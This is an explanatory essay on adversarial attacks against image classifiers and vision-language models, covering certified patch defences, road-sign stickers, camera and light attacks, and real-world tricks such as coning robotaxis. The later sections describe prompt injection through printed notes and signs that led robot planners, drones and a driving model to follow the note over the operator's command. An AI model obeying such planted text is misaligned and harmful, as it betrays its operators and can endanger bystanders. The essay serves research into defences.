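How well adversarial training works depends on which changes it allows. The usual version lets every pixel change, but only by a few steps on a 255-step scale. A sticker leaves most pixels unchanged but can turn a red one black. If training allows changes of up to 8 steps, no pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range, so the network isn't trained on changes as large as those a sticker makes.

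In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained a small road-sign network like the one Eykholt and colleagues had attacked, and tested defences on it. They put stickers, computed to fool the network, on pictures of 40 stop signs. Most versions of standard adversarial training did little better than no defence, and the best classified under 50% of the signs correctly against the stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing got slightly more than 60% right, but its accuracy often fell to nearly zero on faces with adversarial eyeglass frames.

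The usual training did work against the attack it was meant for. One face-recognition network trained on changes of up to 8 steps got 69.4% right against changes of that size, while an undefended network got none right. Against the eyeglass frames, even the best version of the usual training left accuracy under 40%.

Wu's team therefore trained networks on visible rectangles instead:

1. Slide a grey rectangle over the picture to find the position where it raises the loss most.
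2. Keep the rectangle there and compute the most harmful pattern inside it.
3. Train the network to give the resulting picture its correct label.

With squares covering about 5% of the picture, the defended network correctly classified over 90% of the stop signs with stickers and all the clean ones. Its accuracy on road signs in general was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for an undefended network.

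Training with rectangles also protected the network against some other shapes, including the stickers and eyeglass frames. Face-recognition networks trained with rectangles covering 10% of the picture also coped well with patches covering 20%. But the shape used in training can matter, because on road signs, squares worked significantly better than longer rectangles of almost the same area.

The test used only 40 signs, so each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The 90% also applies only to the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried. An attacker who knew about the training could search for longer, use a larger sticker, or spread several stickers over the sign.

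### A guarantee by voting

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer for a given picture, whatever the patch's pattern or position. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. An attacker who stays within the stated limits can't push accuracy on the test pictures below this figure, even with full knowledge of the defence.

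One way to get a guarantee against patch attacks is to limit how much of the evidence a patch can affect. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the picture into narrow, overlapping columns, one starting at each pixel along its width. A network classifies each column alone, with the rest blanked out, or abstains. Each label counts as one vote, and the picture gets the label with the most votes.

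A patch can affect only the columns that it touches. There are at most k of these, where

k = patch width + column width − 1

In the worst case, the patch switches the votes of all k columns from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses k votes and the runner-up gains k, so the lead shrinks by 2k. A label that leads by more than 2k votes is therefore safe.

Suppose 130 columns vote for "stop" and 40 for "speed limit". If the columns are 19 pixels wide and the patch is 7 pixels wide, k is 25. The worst possible result is then 105 votes to 65, so "stop" still wins. The table shows what happens with larger patches.

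| Patch width | k | "Stop", worst case | "Speed limit", worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pixels | 25 | 105 | 65 |
| 26 pixels | 44 | 86 | 84 |
| 32 pixels | 50 | 80 | 90 |

At 32 pixels, the guarantee no longer holds, so counting votes can't rule out a successful attack. Such an attack may not exist, because the attacker would need one pattern that switches almost all of the 50 columns at once.

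Voting lowers ordinary accuracy because a narrow column shows little of the object. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's method labelled only 44.6% of the pictures correctly when there was no attack, and it certified 13.9% against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. PatchGuard, a defence from 2021, also relies on small regions, limiting how much of the picture each internal feature of the network can depend on.

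### Masking the picture twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) lets an ordinary classifier use most of the picture. It covers the picture with one square mask at a time, usually from a set of 36, spaced so that at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever it is. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on a picture of 224 by 224, this takes masks of 64 by 64 pixels.

Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". Most masks leave some of the sticker visible, so most of the masked pictures may get the wrong label. The classifier should label the picture "stop" when a mask hides the sticker. The program then applies a second round of masks to each picture whose label disagreed with the majority. If a picture keeps its label under every second mask, the program returns that label. If no picture passes this test, it returns the majority label.

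The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations, including each mask alone. If all of them give "stop", the program can't return "speed limit" in any of the three ways it might:

- The first masks can't all agree on "speed limit", because the one that hides the sticker gives "stop".
- If "speed limit" is a minority label, it can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the sticker and brings back "stop".
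- If "speed limit" is the majority label, the program finds "stop" among the minority labels. With the sticker hidden, "stop" passes every test in the second round, so the program returns it.

On ImageNet, the best version certified 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the same network without the defence.

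The guarantee weakens as the patch gets larger. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for 64 by 64 pixel patches and to 20.5% for patches covering a quarter of the picture. Splitting the patch also helps an attacker. In a test on 500 pictures, the defence certified 63.2% against a single 2% patch but only 45.8% against two 1% patches.

Checking so many masked pictures takes time. The most accurate version needed about 0.67 seconds per picture, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest using several processors at once or checking only some video frames.

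### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to make masking faster or extend its guarantee. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second round of masks with a simpler rule. The table shows results on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the picture.

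| Defence | Results from | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Xiang and colleagues | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Xiang and colleagues | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Zhou and colleagues | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | Lyu and colleagues | 84.5% | 75.5% |

CertMask's figure needs independent checking because its rule for choosing a label seems to leave room for an attack that the guarantee should exclude. The defence places its masks so that exactly six of them hide any possible patch. If the masked pictures get different labels and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. An attacker who knew this could try to design a sticker that also fails to fool the classifier under a seventh mask. The correct label would then appear seven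 times, and the defence would return the majority label, which could be wrong.

MRCert certifies fewer clean pictures than PatchCURE, but it can certify some pictures that already carry a working patch. Earlier masking defences can't, because without knowing the correct label, they can certify a picture only if the predicted label stays the same under every pair of masks. On a successfully attacked picture, the mask that hides the patch changes the predicted label, so the check always fails.

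Zhou and colleagues tested defences on 500 ImageNet pictures with computed patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The undefended network misclassified all of them. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% but couldn't certify any, while MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified 24.8%. A car with PatchCURE might therefore read a stickered sign correctly but be unable to confirm that the reading was safe.

It is easier to guarantee a warning than a correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested a defence that only warns of a possible patch. In one configuration, its certified accuracy was 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) and German road signs. The patches covered 2% to 2.4% of the picture. However, an attacker could set off the warning on purpose, and the attack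 would still succeed if the car then ignored the stop sign.

### Road signs are harder to certify

The symbol that distinguishes one road sign from another is often small and central, so PatchCleanser's masks can hide it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the pictures.

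On a smaller network, a mask near the edge of the picture caused errors on about 3% of signs, while masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. A 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign when the digits are hidden. The defence couldn't certify this network's predictions for any of the 651 speed limit signs.

The team then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy on ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%. On clean pictures, accuracy with the defence was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network without it. The defence would therefore misread about one clean sign in sixteen, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare.

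Accuracy was 85.7% against actual computed patches. The researchers computed these patches against the network without the masks, so an attacker who planned for the defence might do better. The 60.0% figure is the safer estimate for such an attacker, but it comes from a single training run, and nobody printed the patches.

A 2.4% patch is also small, about 12 cm wide if a sign 75 cm wide fills the picture. Eykholt and colleagues spread several stickers over their stop sign, so a guarantee against one patch of this size wouldn't cover their attack.

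### What the guarantees leave out

The proofs assume that everything outside the patch stays the same, so they don't cover unusual poses, such as an overturned bus. A guarantee for one photograph of a sign also doesn't apply to another taken from a different angle or in the rain.

Someone could also cover the whole sign with a poster or a bag, and no defence that works only on the picture can recover a symbol the camera never saw. An attacker could instead use a patch slightly larger than the defence allows for. Engineers can plan for larger patches. Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating the patch's area by up to four times barely changed ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certifies no ImageNet pictures against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more.

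These methods also protect only the classifier, the step that labels a picture. If a hiding attack stops a car's detector from finding a sign, the classifier never receives a picture of it.

Even within these limits, certified accuracy is measured on a set of labelled test pictures. Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee a correct answer for individual pictures in real use. A driver can't tell from a certified accuracy of 60% whether the classifier is guaranteed to read the next sign correctly.

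### Finding the patch and removing it

Masking defences try every position because the patch could be anywhere. Looking for the patch first is faster. A program might search for an area with unusually sharp changes in colour or an unusually strong effect on the classifier's answer, then blur or paint over it. The classifier needs to run only once or twice, and clean pictures can pass through unchanged.

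This approach depends on the program being able to detect a patch. An attacker who knows how the program works can account for it when designing the sticker, just as they would for changes in distance or lighting. They can then compute a pattern that fools the classifier even after the cleaning step, perhaps by making the sticker smoother so that the program doesn't detect it.

The attacker could also try to make the program remove the wrong area. Saxena and Verma's results on masks suggest that this could work on road signs. If a decoy led the program to paint over the digits of a speed limit, the classifier might misread the sign even if no trace of the sticker remained.

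Patch defences without a proof have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Levine and Feizi describe one that was claimed to have the best results on ImageNet against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Its ordinary accuracy was about 71%, but a new attack designed by other researchers reduced this to 14%. Wu and colleagues say that stronger attacks soon defeated many defences based on rules of thumb. Success against older stickers is therefore weak evidence that a removal method would work against new ones.

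### Several frames, maps and other sensors

A car can combine many video frames, which helps if a sticker fools the classifier only from some positions. But a majority vote across frames wouldn't have stopped Eykholt's abstract stickers.

Wang and colleagues found that some cars store the signs they detect in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to make the car register a false one. Engineers could make false signs less likely to enter the memory by requiring several detections before a sign is stored, but this would also make real signs easier to hide.

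In the earlier example, a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. At each chance, an appearing attack works 10% of the time and a hiding attack works 90% of the time. The table shows how the results over the whole approach to the sign change if the car needs three detections instead of one.

| Detections needed to store a sign | Appearing attack succeeds | Hiding attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
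| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 7% | 93% |

Real frames aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Requiring three detections would also do little against a strong appearing attack, because one with an 80% chance of working in each frame would almost always produce at least three detections in ten frames.

A car can check what its camera detects against a map, which a sticker on a sign can't change. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, the car can slow down anyway. If the camera detects a stop sign in the middle of a motorway, the car can give that detection less weight. This works only where the map is accurate and up to date, and temporary signs at roadworks may be missing from it. Wang and colleagues used temporary signs that weren't on any map, so their tests don't show how much protection maps provide.

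Other sensors help with some failures more than others. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could detect an overturned truck as a solid obstacle even if the camera's software mislabelled it. It could also show that an apparent stop sign is only a picture on the back of a van. Lidar would help less against a thin sticker, which barely changes a sign's shape, and it is poorly suited to reading a printed speed limit. It can also be a target, since Yan and Yin include it among the driving systems that adversarial examples threaten.

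The car also needs a rule for when its sources disagree. If it stops whenever a stop sign appears on either the camera or the map, hiding a sign from the camera alone will fail wherever the map is right, but a false sign could still stop the car. If it stops only when both show a sign, a false sign will usually fail, but hiding a real one from the camera will keep the car from stopping. Missing a real stop sign at a junction is usually more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily. On a motorway, where sudden braking could cause a crash, it may be safer to require agreement.

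## What do people try when nothing limits them to stickers?

Certified defences hold only against patches of a limited size, but attackers can use other methods. People have tried to fool vision systems by tampering with the camera, shining lights, wearing printed clothes and leaving written notes, and some of the tricks that worked needed no computer.

### Lenses, light and clothing

A sticker on the camera affects every image it takes, so the attacker does not need to alter the objects. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a transparent sheet with six small printed dots over a lens. The dots are too close to the lens to be in focus, so they appear as faint blurs that a viewer could mistake for dust. In five videos of a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug, the ResNet-50 classifier gave the intended wrong label in 52.5% of frames and the correct one in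 27%.

The attack was white-box, and the researchers designed each set of dots for one kind of object and one wrong label. They don't report how ResNet-50 did on the same videos without the dots, so some of the errors may have other causes. Even without an attack, the model recognised only 64% of ImageNet's street signs. The attacker also needs physical access to the camera. Covering the lens would be simpler, but software can easily detect a black picture, while faint blurs might go unnoticed for a long time.

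An attacker who uses light doesn't have to touch the camera or the sign, and the light leaves no trace once it is switched off. In *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, Laskov (2026) describes Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone's survey of attacks on cars' vision systems. His examples include a flashlight used to turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign and a T-shirt print used to hide a person. He gives no success rates for either, and a limited search found none for shadow attacks.

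A shirt that keeps a detector from finding its wearer is a hiding attack applied to a person. Someone avoiding a security camera might want one, but in traffic it would endanger the wearer.

Patterns can also disrupt tasks other than naming objects. Yan and Yin list detecting lanes and predicting how other road users will move among the driving tasks at risk. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black and white stripes could make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. A two-camera system typically finds the same point in both images and calculates distance from how far the point shifts between them. When stripes repeat, the system can match one stripe with its neighbour and get the distance wrong. Such errors matter because a car can use distance to avoid an object that its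 classifier has mislabelled.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses camouflage patterns to attack models that answer in text. The attack targets the layers that convert the picture into numbers for the language part of the model, so the pattern doesn't have to be designed for a particular question.

### Written words as labels

Most vision-language models can read words in a picture. This usually helps, because the word on a packet normally matches what is inside. It also lets someone mislead a model by writing the wrong word on an object, which researchers call a typographic attack.

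*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) added a text sticker naming the wrong category to the middle of ImageNet pictures. A model that went by the sticker would score 0%. Instructing the paper's model to ignore text made it more accurate.

*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a much larger test called SCAM, which found that misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Words added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting. A typographic attack may therefore need only a pen, while computing an adversarial patch takes some expertise and usually a surrogate model.

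### Written words as instructions

A vision-language model may also treat text in a picture as an instruction. Exploiting this is a form of prompt injection, in which someone other than the user slips instructions into the material a model is processing. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version that uses printed text in the scene. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or advance knowledge of what the user will ask.

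Such text can also mislead a model by accident. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) considers wearable devices with cameras, which capture signs and posters wherever the wearer goes. If the wearer relies on the device for directions, a wrong answer could put them in danger.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured how often a printed note would change a robot arm's plan. They gave each of three vision-language models a photograph of a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and a command such as "put a fruit in the blue basket". The model had to say which item it would pick up and where it would put that item. An attack succeeded if the model made the choice the note was designed to produce.

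The researchers tried 20 notes with three tabletop arrangements and three commands, and ran each combination ten times. They then repeated the test with three defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, having the same model check the plan in a separate step, and blanking out all text before giving the model the picture. The results table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
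|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Told to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Plan checked separately | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text blanked out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A harmless greeting on the same piece of paper never led to a wrong choice of this kind, so the content of the notes must have mattered. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked either, but the researchers always put the note on the table below the baskets, and a label attached to a basket might have been more convincing. Notes that claimed some kind of authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, and in 6% to 13% on Qwen.

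A more detailed command didn't make the models safer. Gemini followed the notes 41.2% of the time when the command spelled out the sorting rule, and 21.3% when it only named the destination. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives a note something to overwrite.

The models also had to explain their choices. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the explanation mentioned the note, so the models had apparently read it correctly and followed it instead of the operator. Unlike a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, these models can describe the scene accurately and still do the wrong thing.

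Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to its overlooking text in the scene, and warn that a more noticeable note might work better. Qwen mentioned the note in roughly 24% of trials, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini. But overlooking the text seems to be only part of the reason, because Qwen also rejected the note in about 79% of the trials where it mentioned it, compared with 23% for GPT-4o and 42% for Gemini. These estimates are rough because the researchers sorted the explanations by keyword.

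The 1,800 attack trials per model cover only 180 different combinations, and the researchers used a setting that makes a model answer in nearly the same way each time, so the repeats add little evidence. The trials used still photographs, so no robot acted on the plans, and two of the three models were already old when the study appeared in August 2026. The defences look promising, but the researchers didn't test them against notes written to get past them. Blanking out all text would also stop a robot from reading the label on a medicine bottle.

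*CHAI* (2025) used a program to optimise the wording and appearance of a sign. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports the main results. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign made a drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one 68.1% of the time. The rate rose to 92% in a more interactive simulation. Attacks on DriveLM, a vision-language model for driving, succeeded 81.8% of the time. In one example, the attack led DriveLM to select a turn across an occupied pedestrian crossing.

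According to TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers*, a drone also mistook an ordinary vehicle for a police car after the researchers added words to the vehicle. All the tests took place in simulations or controlled settings. Ismail (2026) reports in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that the tests included a miniature robotic car and that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing self-driving cars yet.

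### The Marines and the cardboard box

DARPA, the US military's research agency, once let a group of Marines try to beat a detector however they liked. The detector was part of Squad X, a programme meant to help small military units notice people approaching them. Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose retold it in January 2023 in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

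A squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to get close enough to touch the robot before it detected them, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and people could hear them giggling the whole way. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, which quotes parts of the passage, adds that the system stood in the middle of a roundabout.

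Somersaulting is a change of pose, like turning a bus onto its roof. The box hid the Marines' bodies, and the tree gave one of them a different outline. The training data showed people walking, so all of these were out-of-distribution inputs. The Marines knew what the network had been trained on because they were the people in the training data, so they could guess what that data lacked. They didn't need the network's weights or even its scores.

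A human guard would have been suspicious of a moving box with giggling coming from it, even if the guard couldn't see the two Marines inside. The system could apparently recognize only a walking person.

The story comes from one official, Phil Root of DARPA, who told it to Scharre from memory. A limited search found no technical report on the test. Neither Task & Purpose nor HotHardware mentions a control, such as a Marine who walked up to the robot normally that day. If the system would have missed him too, the tricks weren't what fooled it. Eight attempts is also a small sample. A system that caught 30% of such intruders would still miss all eight about 6% of the time, and the four Marines who worked in pairs hardly count as four separate attempts.

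Scharre told Task & Purpose that the results don't indicate what AI could do in 2023. So the test illustrates how people look for a weakness, but it is poor evidence of how often they would find one in a current system.

### Traffic cones

Activists in San Francisco have stopped robotaxis on public roads by putting a traffic cone on the car's bonnet, a tactic known as coning. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car can't pass.

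The car's classifier may be working perfectly in such a case, because the object really is a cone. The mistake is to treat the cone as a sign of roadworks, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix that. Engineers would have to change how the car responds to cones without making it ignore the ones that road workers put out.

In Denver, police linked one man to about 30 incidents after Waymo launched its service there in September 2026. He reportedly stopped his car in front of the robotaxis, put cones around them and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* quotes a Waymo investigator who told police that the company had recorded the same suspect using cones each time. He also blocked the road with his car, so it is hard to tell how much the cones helped to stop the robotaxis, though a human driver could have got out and moved them.

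Cuthbertson reports cleaning costs of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, while Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts the total cost so far at about $2,000.

### Covering the sign or knocking it over

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that many researchers were defending against attackers who didn't exist. They identified more than fifty papers on defences that seemed to follow the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. They also asked what real attackers have to do, and found that almost none need to keep their changes small.

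| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody must be able to tell that the input has changed | No convincing example found |
| The content must survive | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| The input must not look suspicious | A banned person trying to pass face-recognition cameras and guards |
| The input must still do its job | Malware that has to run |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

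People watching an illegal stream of a match don't mind a cropped picture, so the streamer can change nearly every pixel to get past an automatic copyright check, as long as viewers can still follow the play.

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign is useless from every distance and in any light. A computed sticker takes far more work, and Wang and colleagues later found that such stickers often fail on real cars.

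Gilmer and colleagues also point out that signs blow over in the wind and that people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Self-driving cars have to handle both even when nobody is attacking them. A classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often might make a car less safe.

To show that resistance to small changes doesn't carry over to large ones, researchers tested a network with the best available defence for pictures of handwritten digits, which was designed to withstand small changes to every pixel. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each picture at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network. It took a median of six tries to find a line that caused an error.

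People with no special training find such errors too. Gilmer's team searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that says whether a picture shows a hot dog. They found users who had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. People mostly post their successes, so these posts don't measure how often the app was wrong.

The granola bar is an example of what Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack. The attacker changes nothing and tries ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Repeated tries help the attacker, as they do in an appearing attack on a moving car.

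Some defences make it easier to find an unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong. The road-sign defence by Saxena, Verma and colleagues, for example, lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 93.7%. Someone who tried 20 clean signs at random would find at least one error 73% of the time with the defence and 15% of the time without it.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh such errors. He thought that what matters for security is how easily an attacker can find an error, whether it works repeatedly and whether other models share it. A defence can then be worth some extra mistakes, depending on how often attackers appear. If it costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points under attack, it pays off when the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

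c / (c + g)

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 5 percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by 60 would improve overall accuracy if attackers supplied more than 7.7% of the inputs. The paper gives a similar figure, 7.1%, for one published defence. Attackers probably supply a far smaller share of the road signs a classifier sees, but one successful attack could do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

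### When an opponent picks the next input

The argument about stop signs applies more widely. Write p(x) for how often an input x occurs, and let r(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Then

accuracy = the sum over all inputs of p(x) × r(x)

A test set estimates this average from past inputs, so errors on rare inputs, such as overturned buses, hardly affect it. An opponent doesn't choose inputs according to p and needs only one input where r(x) is 0.

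Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The experiment used artificial data with an unusually simple geometric structure, so the result may not apply to photographs.

Attackers don't always succeed. Most of the published sign attacks failed on real cars, and the notes that looked like labels never fooled the robot planners. A classifier can have many weaknesses that a particular attacker can't find or exploit. Accuracy also matters, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for someone to find by trial and error.

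We can't infer from a classifier's accuracy on past inputs how often a determined opponent will fool it, because that also depends on what the opponent knows, how many attempts they get and what each attempt requires. To estimate the success rate, someone has to play the opponent, as the Marines did, with as few rules as a real opponent would have.

Camouflage and disguises fool people too, not just neural networks. Gilmer and colleagues also apply the argument to text classifiers, such as spam filters, because the people these classifiers are meant to stop choose what to write.

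### What holds attackers back

Attacks take effort and carry risks. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymo cars, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. The complaint alleges that he once dived onto a car's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors. But punishment is far from certain. When someone egged Waymo cars in Denver, prosecutors said at first that they didn't think a crime had occurred, because the eggs had done no damage. Officials were still looking into it in early December 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

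A simple trick can also fool a classifier without helping the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues consider a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The driver gains nothing if the error leads a person to review the photograph. Similarly, an imperfect malware classifier can be useful as long as attackers would lose more than they gain by evading it.

If the attacker has to act first and keeps using the same method, the defender can also collect examples of the attack and train on them. DARPA's engineers could have added somersaults and cardboard boxes to the training data on the eighth day. The Marines could then have tried something else, and Scharre expects that people "will always have the ability to evolve". Retraining helps most when a new trick is hard to invent and the defender can respond quickly, but it helps less when the attacker needs to succeed only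 once, as an intruder at a military base might.

Some newer vision-language models name objects in unusual poses almost as well as people do, so they might also recognise a somersaulting Marine. An operator could ask such a model whether anything in the scene looks odd, which a detector trained only on walking people can't answer. But the ability to read and follow instructions creates weaknesses that the simpler detector doesn't have. For example, a printed note can redirect a robot that uses a vision-language model.

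A mistake by the classifier also doesn't have to cause an accident. Ismail points out that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. He finds attacks with written commands more alarming because the sign may cause the system to override its other precautions. In the CHAI tests, the driving model could still recognise the pedestrians when it decided to turn. An emergency brake that the language model doesn't control should be harder to defeat this way, though an attacker could still try to mislead its sensors.

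Safeguards don't help against every attacker. A person with a cone wants the car to stop, and a cautious car stops when it is unsure. Making the car more cautious would reduce the danger from a hidden stop sign but make the car easier to trap. Waymo's engineers could let it drive around cones more readily, at the risk that it would drive into real roadworks.
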